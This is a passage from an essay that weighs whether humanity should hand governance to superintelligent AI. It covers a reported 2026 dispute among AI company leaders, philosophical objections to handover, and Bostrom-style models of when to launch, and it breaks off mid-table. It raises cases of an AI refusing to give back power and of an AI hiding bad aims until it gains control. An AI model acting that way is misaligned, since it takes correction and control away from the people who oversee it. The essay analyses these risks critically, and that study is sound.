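2. If people keep the final say, they will sometimes overrule the AI wrongly, which costs lives and species.
3. It is irrational or wrong to accept those losses just to stay in charge.

Therefore people should give the AI the final say.

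Axios described a version of this reasoning in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Supporters argue that if AI has clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping control from it is irrational and perhaps even wrong. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or stop.

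The comparison with self-driving cars supports giving AI a task such as driving. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, analysts can count them, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Governments also have to choose which goals to pursue, and the comparison does not support giving AI that choice.

An AI can also advise without authority, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise. Suppose people alone would get 60 of 100 important decisions right and the AI would get 95 right. If people take its advice in 90 cases and use their own judgement in 10, picked more or less at random, they get about 0.95 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 91.5 right. Handing over the decisions would add only 3.5. If people ignored half of the advice, they would get 77.5 right, and handover would add 17.5. The argument is therefore strong only if people often ignore good advice. Governments have done so on climate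 change, despite hearing much the same warning from scientists since 1990.

Some supporters worry more about moral mistakes than about disasters. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues for handing off to AIs that think hard about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions differ greatly from current practice. Its author fears that AI could otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today. Earlier generations accepted slavery, which appals people now, and later generations may be just as appalled by what people now do to animals or, if the ecocentrists are right, to forests. The author accepts that someone could oppose any handover but still prefer AIs of this kind if one happens.

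### The dispute of November 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times on 18 November that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". He said control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that people in Silicon Valley increasingly consider or advocate handing it over, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He also said that if curing cancer means losing all control over the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

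Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was responding to an Anthropic employee who had announced using Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. If he is right, refusing to hand over power isn't enough, and companies would also have to avoid building such an AI.

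The Axios report, published on 25 November, said that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The talk of forfeiting free will came from critics, who saw a slippery slope. Mills also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

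Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He accused Axios of confusing that with "the more prosaic idea" that AI will do more tasks by itself (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He said he had mixed views on such tasks. He thinks letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. But he also thinks companies may need to slow some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026).

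Axios stood by its story, and both sides could be right. Amodei denied holding a view himself, while the report's main claim was about his employees. The view he denied was also stronger than the one they reportedly hold, because giving up free will goes much further than giving up some decisions.

His own statements don't all clearly fit this distinction. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn things over to AI, which fits if he meant something like emergency braking. But distributing resources is a large part of what governments do, and in a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems do this according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. He raised this only as one possibility, and said the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

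In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects to Amodei's appeal to democracy, arguing that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

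Altman, Wang and Amodei all say they oppose handing control to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the divide may be narrower than the rhetoric implies, which leaves a practical disagreement about when performing tasks becomes governing.

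### Knowing better and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund has a reply to people who claim power because they are wiser: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone gives them a right to rule. Similarly, a dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his meals.

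Estlund thinks that authority over other people requires a justification that every reasonable person could accept, but reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A Catholic, a utilitarian and an ecocentrist would judge an AI's wisdom by different standards. If the AI qualified by one of their standards, the other two would have to live under a ruler chosen by a test they reject.

One reply is that the neighbour's diet harms mainly himself, while bad climate policy harms other people. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to suffer high-stakes decisions made incompetently, as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. This is a serious complaint against existing governments, but it doesn't settle who should replace them. When a jury has been incompetent, the defendant gets a new trial, and nobody proposes letting the most intelligent person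 available decide the verdict instead.

Estlund's own book contains a better argument for handover. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured, and the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him to refuse it. Someone who believes that rejecting a wise AI would lead to deaths could say that humanity is in the passenger's position.

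But the passenger's duty is clear to any reasonable person, and it ends when the injured are safe. The case might justify giving an AI authority to order people out of a valley below a failing dam. It gives much less support for letting an AI decide how land is used for the next century, because people would still disagree about that after hearing all the facts.

### Living under a kind master

Some philosophers think that freedom requires more than being left alone. Philip Pettit, who revived this old republican idea in the 1990s, uses the example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit considers the slave unfree because he can do as he likes only as long as the master stays kind. In his view, people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, even power that goes unused. After a handover, everybody would be in the slave's position, however well the AI treated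 them.

Supporters of handover could answer that an AI with fixed and sound aims is more like a good law than a master, since it can't change its mind on a whim. But a legislature can repeal a bad law. If nobody can change the AI's aims, its power has no check, and if the company that trained it can change them, that company is the real ruler.

A second answer is that unchecked power already exists. A farmer in Bangladesh has no vote in the countries whose emissions help to flood her fields, and people not yet born have no vote anywhere. A fair-minded AI might protect them better than any present government does. This is probably the best argument from freedom for handing decisions to an AI. But on Pettit's view, the farmer needs some power over those who can harm her, and an AI she can't challenge doesn't give her that. International law has begun to, very slowly. In July 2025, after a campaign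 led by Vanuatu, the International Court of Justice said in a non-binding opinion that states have legal duties to prevent climate harm and may have to pay for breaching them.

### Testing judgement before trusting it

In the thought experiment, the reader assumes the AI is wise. In practice, someone would have to check whether it is. The obvious way is to look at its record, but this works far better for small decisions than for large ones.

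Suppose each decision carries the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of *n* decisions in a row without a disaster is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest *p* that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

where the approximation holds if *n* is large.

| Clean record | Chance of disaster per decision that it can't rule out |
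|---|---|
| 10,000 flood warnings | 0.03% |
| 30 national energy plans | 9.5% |
| 3 attempts to change the global climate | 63% |

Decisions about the whole planet are so rare, and their results so slow to appear, that an AI could govern for a lifetime without building up a convincing record. Success at flood warnings wouldn't show that it could make these decisions well either, since weighing farmland against wild species takes different abilities. An AI with bad aims might also behave well until it had power.

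People can trust some work even if its author has no track record. Other mathematicians, and computers, can check a proof step by step, whoever wrote it, but nobody can check in this way how many farms it is worth giving up to save a species of frog.

A reader replying to the essay on Forethought's site demanded that AI first show virtue in the face of real pain and possible extinction, and compared untested AI to people who have spent their lives in an affluent bubble. This standard might exclude a good judge that had never suffered. But it does show that an AI's fluent answers to moral questions are weak evidence of what it would do with power.

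Voters choose presidents on limited evidence, but they can vote a president out after four years. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence before letting an AI make the decisions, because it may be harder to remove.

### Taking power back

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people should start by asking how to arrange their institutions so that bad rulers do limited damage and can be removed without bloodshed, rather than by asking "Who should rule?" By that test, a fairly foolish government that voters can remove may be preferable to a wise one that they can't.

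A natural compromise is to hand over power for a fixed period. The Romans did this with dictators, whom they appointed in emergencies for at most six months. The arrangement worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office with no time limit and Caesar took it for life.

An AI with sound aims wouldn't share Caesar's ambition, but the argument for handover would give it a reason to hold on to power as he did. If it is wrong for people to keep power when doing so leads to more deaths, it is also wrong for the AI to return power when that would lead to more deaths. An AI that accepted the argument would refuse to step down whenever it expected people to govern worse, and on the argument's first premise it would always expect that. To prevent this, people would have to build in a willingness to step down that overrides the argument, which would mean keeping the final say themselves.

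People might also lose the ability to govern. In the discussion of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a reader points out that a successful handoff makes this worse, because nobody would notice the loss while the AI performs well. Keeping people practised at making decisions would then look like a waste of money. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes Altman's warning about losing control of the future.

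The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In that case, AI would have gained authority gradually through the tasks people gave it, without a formal transfer or anyone deciding that it should.

### Putting democracy on hold for the climate

Amodei argued that the case against autocratic rule applies equally to rule by AI, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. Some environmentalists, by contrast, had already argued for rule by human experts.

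In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australian physician David Shearman and the philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith argued that liberal democracies can't respond to the ecological crisis, because voters want consumption and companies influence politicians. They proposed authoritarian government by experts, including specially trained philosopher-ecologists. The idea of rule by experts goes back to Plato's philosopher-kings.

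James Lovelock, who later placed his hopes in machines, told the Guardian in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war. "It may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while," he said. Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, but Parliament kept sitting, and in May 1940 a debate there led Neville Chamberlain to resign as prime minister. The United States held its 1944 presidential election on schedule. Wars also usually end within a few years, while managing the climate will take generations.

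Political scientists have tested whether autocracies in fact do better:

- Quan Li and Rafael Reuveny (2006) examined five kinds of environmental damage, including carbon dioxide emissions and deforestation. More democracy went with less of all five.
- Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger climate commitments, but the effect on their emissions was ambiguous.
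- Marina Povitkina (2018) studied 144 countries between 1970 and 2011. More democracy went with lower emissions only where corruption was low.
- Luke Sanford (2023) used satellite records of forests. Countries lost forest faster after becoming democratic, and also in years with close elections, apparently because politicians let voters clear land in return for support.

China is the usual counterexample. It installs more than half of the world's new solar power, but it also builds most of the new coal plants. Bruce Gilley, who studied its climate policy in 2012, found that the system was better at producing policies quickly than at producing results.

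These findings are mostly correlations, and countries differ in many ways besides their constitutions. Still, the findings give little reason to expect that suspending elections would lower emissions. Povitkina's result suggests that reducing corruption would be a better first step.

The evidence against Shearman and Smith's proposal is stronger than the evidence against handing decisions to an AI. Human autocrats need to keep generals and business allies loyal, and often do so by granting them mining and logging rights. A wise AI might not need such allies. But no one has data on government by wise AIs, and supporters of Plato's philosopher-kings made much the same claim about those rulers.

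### Four decisions

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it needs a test for cases in between. A job is more like a task if people agree on its aim, can check the result and can stop the work. It is more like governing if it forces some people to bear a loss for a purpose they dispute.

| Decision | Do people agree on the aim? | Can they check the result? | Can they stop or reverse it? |
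|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing flood warnings | Yes | Within days | Yes |
| Running a power grid | Mostly, except on who loses power first | Quickly | Yes, with a backup |
| Cooling the planet with particles | No | Over decades, and only in part | Only slowly |
| Limiting births | No | Over decades | Too late for those affected |

Issuing a flood warning is a task, because a family that receives one can still decide to stay. Other decisions about floods are different. In May 2011, US Army engineers blew open a levee in Missouri to save the town of Cairo, Illinois, and relieve pressure on levees elsewhere, flooding about 130,000 acres of mostly farmland. An AI might have predicted the river better than the engineers did, but the farmers were entitled to have an official answer for the choice and to challenge it in court. Missouri sued to stop the flooding and lost.

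An AI can reasonably have more independence in running a power grid, because the decisions come too fast for people. In February 2021 the Texas grid came within five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks, and its operators prevented it by cutting off power to millions of customers. Choosing who loses power first is a political decision, but officials can make it beforehand, as a list of priorities, and leave the switching to a machine. They can also correct the list later, as Texas did when it changed its rules after the cuts hit gas facilities that were supplying power stations.

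Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would affect everyone, and countries don't agree on the right temperature. A low-lying island state might want more cooling than Russia does. The effects also depend on where the particles are. In a 2013 modelling study, Jim Haywood and colleagues found that particles concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere would bring drought to the Sahel, while particles in the Southern Hemisphere would make it greener. If the spraying stopped suddenly after some decades, much of the warming it had masked would return within years.

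An AI could handle technical tasks such as designing the aircraft, predicting rainfall and watching for side effects. But deciding whether to start, how far to cool the planet and how much to pay people who lose their rain means choosing whose interests come first. Better forecasts would narrow the disagreement over these choices without ending it. Governments might argue for so long that many people would die of heat, and supporters of handing the decisions to an AI are right to count those deaths against leaving them to governments.

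China has tried limiting births, partly on the advice of Song Jian, who had worked on missile guidance. In the late 1970s, he used control theory and a computer to project China's population a century ahead. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how much his projections contributed to the one-child policy, which began in 1980. Officials enforced it with fines, forced abortions and, in 1983 alone, about 20 million sterilisations. Births per woman had already fallen by more than half in the 1970s. China's population is now shrinking, and its government is trying to stop the decline.

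Suppose an AI correctly calculated that a limit on births would save a thousand species. The limit would work slowly. Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook calculated in 2014 that even a worldwide one-child policy would probably leave 5 to 10 billion people in 2100. Most people would also deny a parliament the right to order sterilisations, whatever the majority, so people have no legitimate power of this kind to hand over to an AI. The AI could still tell couples what it had found and help provide schooling and contraception to women who want them, which lowers birth rates without forcing anyone.

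## Weighing the cost of delay against the danger of haste

Testing an AI and keeping people in charge of its decisions both take time. Meanwhile, people die and species go extinct, and a more capable AI might have saved some of them. But a dangerous system launched too early could kill everyone. How these losses compare depends largely on whether people who don't exist yet count.

### Why a long future favours caution

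In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.

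Parfit was taking the impersonal view, which counts the good of possible future people as well as that of people alive now. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many possible lives we would lose through delay. It supposes that people might one day settle our local supercluster of galaxies, which has around 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, we would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay. This seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

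Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay costs a few years of a very long future, while extinction costs all of it. Suppose the future would last *T* years, all equally good. A delay of *d* years loses a share *d*/*T* of its value. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it gains at least a share Δ. The delay is therefore worthwhile whenever

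*d* < Δ × *T*

If humanity's future would last one billion years and a delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or 10 million years. Bostrom, who assumed an even longer future, estimated over 10 million years. By the same formula, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

The argument requires a long future, though not space travel. If humanity faced a one-in-five chance of extinction every century, whatever it did about AI, it could expect to last only about 500 years. Reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about five years.

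Many people also doubt that possible people count morally. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they don't seem to have wronged anyone, since nobody is worse off. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then a catastrophe for the eight billion people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

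Stefan Schubert and colleagues put a version of Parfit's question to members of the public in 2019. Most did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked without further explanation, but more did when told to consider the long-term consequences.

### If only the living count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today matter. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI with the right aims could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

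He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, since global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 31. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

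(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of immediate death, people could expect an average of 140 more years, over three times as many as without the launch.

The threshold is much lower if success extends life less. If people could expect 60 remaining years instead of 1,400, a launch would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

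In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that this simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy and leaves out much that matters. He doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable.

#### The best time to wait

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year, and that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the reduction in danger outweighs the deaths during that year.

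Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, each of whom would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so waiting also loses about two points. The best wait is therefore about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses about 1.25, and the best wait is over nine years.

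If the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a share *g* each year, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all.

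| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, but a reader recalculated it as 31.4, which matches the formula. Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. They are shorter when it improves very fast, because people soon have the safety they were waiting for, and when it hardly improves, because they gain little by waiting.

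The model probably overestimates the harm of a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most real deaths come late in life. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting a year in the 20% example would lose about 0.6 points and still gain two, so the best wait would be years rather than months.

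Bostrom also varies the model's assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait in the 20% example grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If he also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that people dislike gambling with their lives, the wait falls to 1.1 years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in this version is 8.4 years, and launching then still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

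#### Fast first, then slow

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards building a system capable of superintelligence and then pause briefly before putting it into full use. During the pause, researchers could study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use its abilities in their own work.

He therefore assumes that safety improves fastest just after such a system exists, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the two fast periods end, so these lengths largely follow from his assumptions. It makes sense to pause while safety research is going unusually well, but nobody knows how long that would last.

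*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly finds that an early pause isn't always best, since stronger models can make safety research more productive. But a later pause gives no protection against dangers that arise before it. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving AI development into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

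In a further version of the model, where people can test the system, the best policy is to launch soon if it keeps passing its tests and wait if it keeps failing them, rather than to set a fixed launch date. This policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Who gains from haste

Bostrom's model is directly relevant to the claim that people restrain AI out of self-interest. Under many of his assumptions, the average living person gains from a fairly early launch, and a longer delay mainly protects people not yet born. Someone who accepted those assumptions and still wanted a long pause would give up some of their own expected lifespan for others.

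A small sacrifice in life expectancy allows a much longer delay. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked how long people would wait to launch superintelligence if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20% starting risk, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the chance of catastrophe at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

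Damon Binder found a similar conflict in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). In his model, other dangers such as war threaten humanity until it has a superintelligent AI, which then removes them. If those dangers have a yearly chance *λ* of destroying humanity, and the danger from launching the AI shrinks at a rate *r*, the chance of surviving both is highest if people launch when the danger from AI has fallen to

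*λ* / (*λ* + *r*)

A person or a government can perish while humanity survives, so a selfish decision-maker faces more danger than humanity does and has less reason to wait. The table applies the formula to three decision-makers, assuming the danger from AI shrinks by 10% a year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger without AI | Danger from AI at the best launch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% | About 1% |
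| A government's, if it fears a major war | 1% | About 9% |
| The average living person's, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | About 20% |

Binder points out that safety research can backfire under these conditions. Suppose researchers publish a method that lowers the danger from 15% to 5%. The government in the table, which would have waited at 15%, now launches at once, although humanity would be better off waiting until the danger was near 1%.

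Interests also differ among the living. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 67%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only at risks below 22%. Bostrom argues that the poor, like the old and the ill, have more reason than most to want an early launch. The charge of selfishness has some force against a healthy and comfortable 30-year-old who wants a long pause only for her own safety, since the pause may deprive a dying man of his last chance of a cure. But if the danger is high enough, even the dying man may do better to wait a little.

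### Objections to the gamble

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared two choices. The first would immediately kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 more years of life. The second is a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years. The average lifespan is the same in both. Nearly everyone would find the first choice horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have children.

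Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that many people object to very unequal outcomes, which the certain killing guarantees. But the distinction between killing and allowing only weakly supports a launch, because a company that launches an AI with a known 20% chance of killing everyone isn't just letting something happen.

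In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. He thinks the average person would be appalled by an offer to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He also faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone took such a risk.

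The comparison with surgery fails on consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and is the only one who can die in it, whereas a few executives or officials could launch a superintelligence that endangers everyone. In a poll cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Respondents to such polls aren't asked to compare the danger with a real chance of a much longer life, so their answers don't fully address Bostrom's argument.

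Bostrom has said that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, and that he was studying one part of a more complicated ethics. Häggström finds this too convenient, because policymakers may use the conclusions without that qualification.

The argument also relies heavily on the assumption of near-immortality. Bostrom told one reader that he had chosen 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. Still, his argument holds even if there is considerable doubt about the assumption. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 more years, and the threshold would be 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be about 25%.

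Doubts about who would get the treatment matter more. If only the very rich could afford it, everyone else would share the danger and gain little. Narrow AI or ordinary medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The person-affecting view is also hard to reconcile with wanting to save the Earth. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who have not been born. Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two an entirely different set of people will be alive than would have been otherwise. Someone who counts only people who would exist in any case therefore has little reason to protect the climate of 2200. Most environmentalists do care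 about whoever will be alive then, and if those people count, an AI that prevents them from ever living does serious harm.

### The climate price of a year's delay

The rescue argument is about the Earth, so the most relevant harm from delay is extra warming. No one has published an estimate of this harm, but a rough one is fairly easy to calculate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

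If a helpful AI arrives a year late, every saving it brings also arrives a year late. Added up over the decades, the loss equals one year of those savings at their full size. The highest estimate by Stern and colleagues is 5.4 billion tonnes a year, which gives

5.4 / 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.002°C

A much more generous assumption is that AI would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions, which are now about 42 billion tonnes a year. A year's delay would then add about 0.02°C of warming.

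| Length of delay | Warming if AI would save 5.4 billion tonnes a year | Warming if AI would end all carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.0003°C | 0.002°C |
| 1 year | 0.002°C | 0.02°C |
| 10 years | 0.02°C | 0.2°C |
| 30 years | 0.07°C | 0.6°C |

Both columns probably overstate the harm of restraint. The savings of 5.4 billion tonnes come from existing kinds of AI, most of which would stay in use during a pause on frontier models. Emissions should also fall somewhat without AI, so AI that arrived later would have less to cut.

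Treating all 5.4 billion tonnes as carbon dioxide, however, understates the warming at first. Part of the total is methane from livestock, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but mostly breaks down within a few decades, so the extra warming would later fade.

A six-week delay, such as Anthropic's, would hardly affect the temperature under any assumption. A halt of several decades could add 0.6°C of warming if AI would otherwise have ended emissions, which is more than the 0.5°C between the Paris limit of 1.5°C and a 2°C world.

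### Losses that nobody can undo

Even a few thousandths of a degree of warming affects the whole planet. In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated the deaths caused by each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. If the world warms by about 4°C by 2100, every 4,434 tonnes causes one extra death from heat by the end of the century. If warming is held to about 2.4°C, one extra death takes roughly 9,300 tonnes. At these rates, 5.4 billion tonnes would cause between 0.6 and 1.2 million deaths, and a full year of carbon dioxide emissions would cause between 4.5 and 9.5 million.

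These figures are very uncertain and exclude deaths from floods, failed harvests and war. But they are far too large to dismiss, and cooling the planet later would not reverse these deaths.

Species can't be replaced either. Mark Urban combined 485 studies in 2024 and found that about one species in 50 would be at risk of extinction with 1.5°C of warming, and about one in 20 with 2.7°C. If the share at risk rises evenly between those temperatures and there are 10 million species, an extra 0.002°C would endanger about 600 of them, and 0.02°C nearly 5,000. Many species also lose their habitat to farming, so a delay in finding cheap substitutes for beef could endanger more species than the extra warming alone would.

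A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. In 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues identified 16 systems with such thresholds. They estimated that one of these, the Greenland ice sheet, will start an irreversible collapse somewhere between 0.8 and 3.0°C of warming. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and warming peaks within it, an extra 0.002°C has about a one-in-900 chance of crossing it, and an extra 0.02°C has about a one-in-120 chance. The ice holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres, though the melting would take many centuries.

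#### Comparing irreversible losses

An AI catastrophe would also be irreversible. Suppose a year's delay causes 1.2 million deaths through its effect on the climate. If only human deaths count, then in a world of about 8.2 billion people, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 1.2 million / 8.2 billion, or about one in 7,000. If AI would have ended all emissions, the delay has to lower that chance by about one in 900.

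These are small reductions for anyone who puts the danger at several per cent. If the risk were 5%, for example, a year of safety research would have to lower it to about 4.9% to justify the delay in the case with more climate deaths. For someone who puts the danger at one in 100,000, no delay could lower it enough to outweigh the climate deaths.

Illness and old age kill about 60 million people a year, about 50 times as many as the climate deaths from losing 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions savings. Bostrom's case for haste is therefore much stronger than the climate case, provided that AI could prevent most deaths from illness and old age.

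Most stories of an AI catastrophe involve harm to other species as well as to people. An AI that used up the oxygen in the air, as in Russell's example, would kill nearly all animals too. One that covered the land with power stations and data centres would destroy more habitat than farming has. An ecocentrist might object to comparing only human deaths, and might even think that other species would be better off without people, but the species lost in a year's delay are a reason for haste only if the AI is unlikely to endanger many more.

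#### What waiting can teach

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people might later learn that the land is worth more undeveloped, they have an additional reason to wait, because they can still develop it later but can't restore it once they have.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose that a system has a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Launching it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 units on average. Suppose that waiting a year reduces the good to 90 units, but tests during that year reveal whether the system is harmful. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 units, because people cancel the launch if the system is harmful. If the tests reveal nothing and the harm stays the same, launching after a year is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5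 units, which is worse than launching now.

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to learn something or make the system safer. A government that orders a pause but funds no research during it accepts the harm of waiting and gets little of the benefit.

Standard economic theory predicts that investors will wait when a decision is irreversible and its outcome is very uncertain. David Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AI, even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe.

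### Extinction risks that AI might remove

A very capable AI might also protect humanity from other threats to its existence, such as asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and new diseases. Each year without that protection carries some danger, which counts against delay.

The risk of human extinction from natural causes is very small. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if natural disasters often wiped out species like ours. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record to estimate that the yearly risk is probably below one in 87,000. At exactly that rate, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of surviving this long.

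Human activity is much more dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the risks of extinction and other permanent disasters over the next hundred years. He presents these estimates as rough judgements, since most of these disasters have never happened.

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
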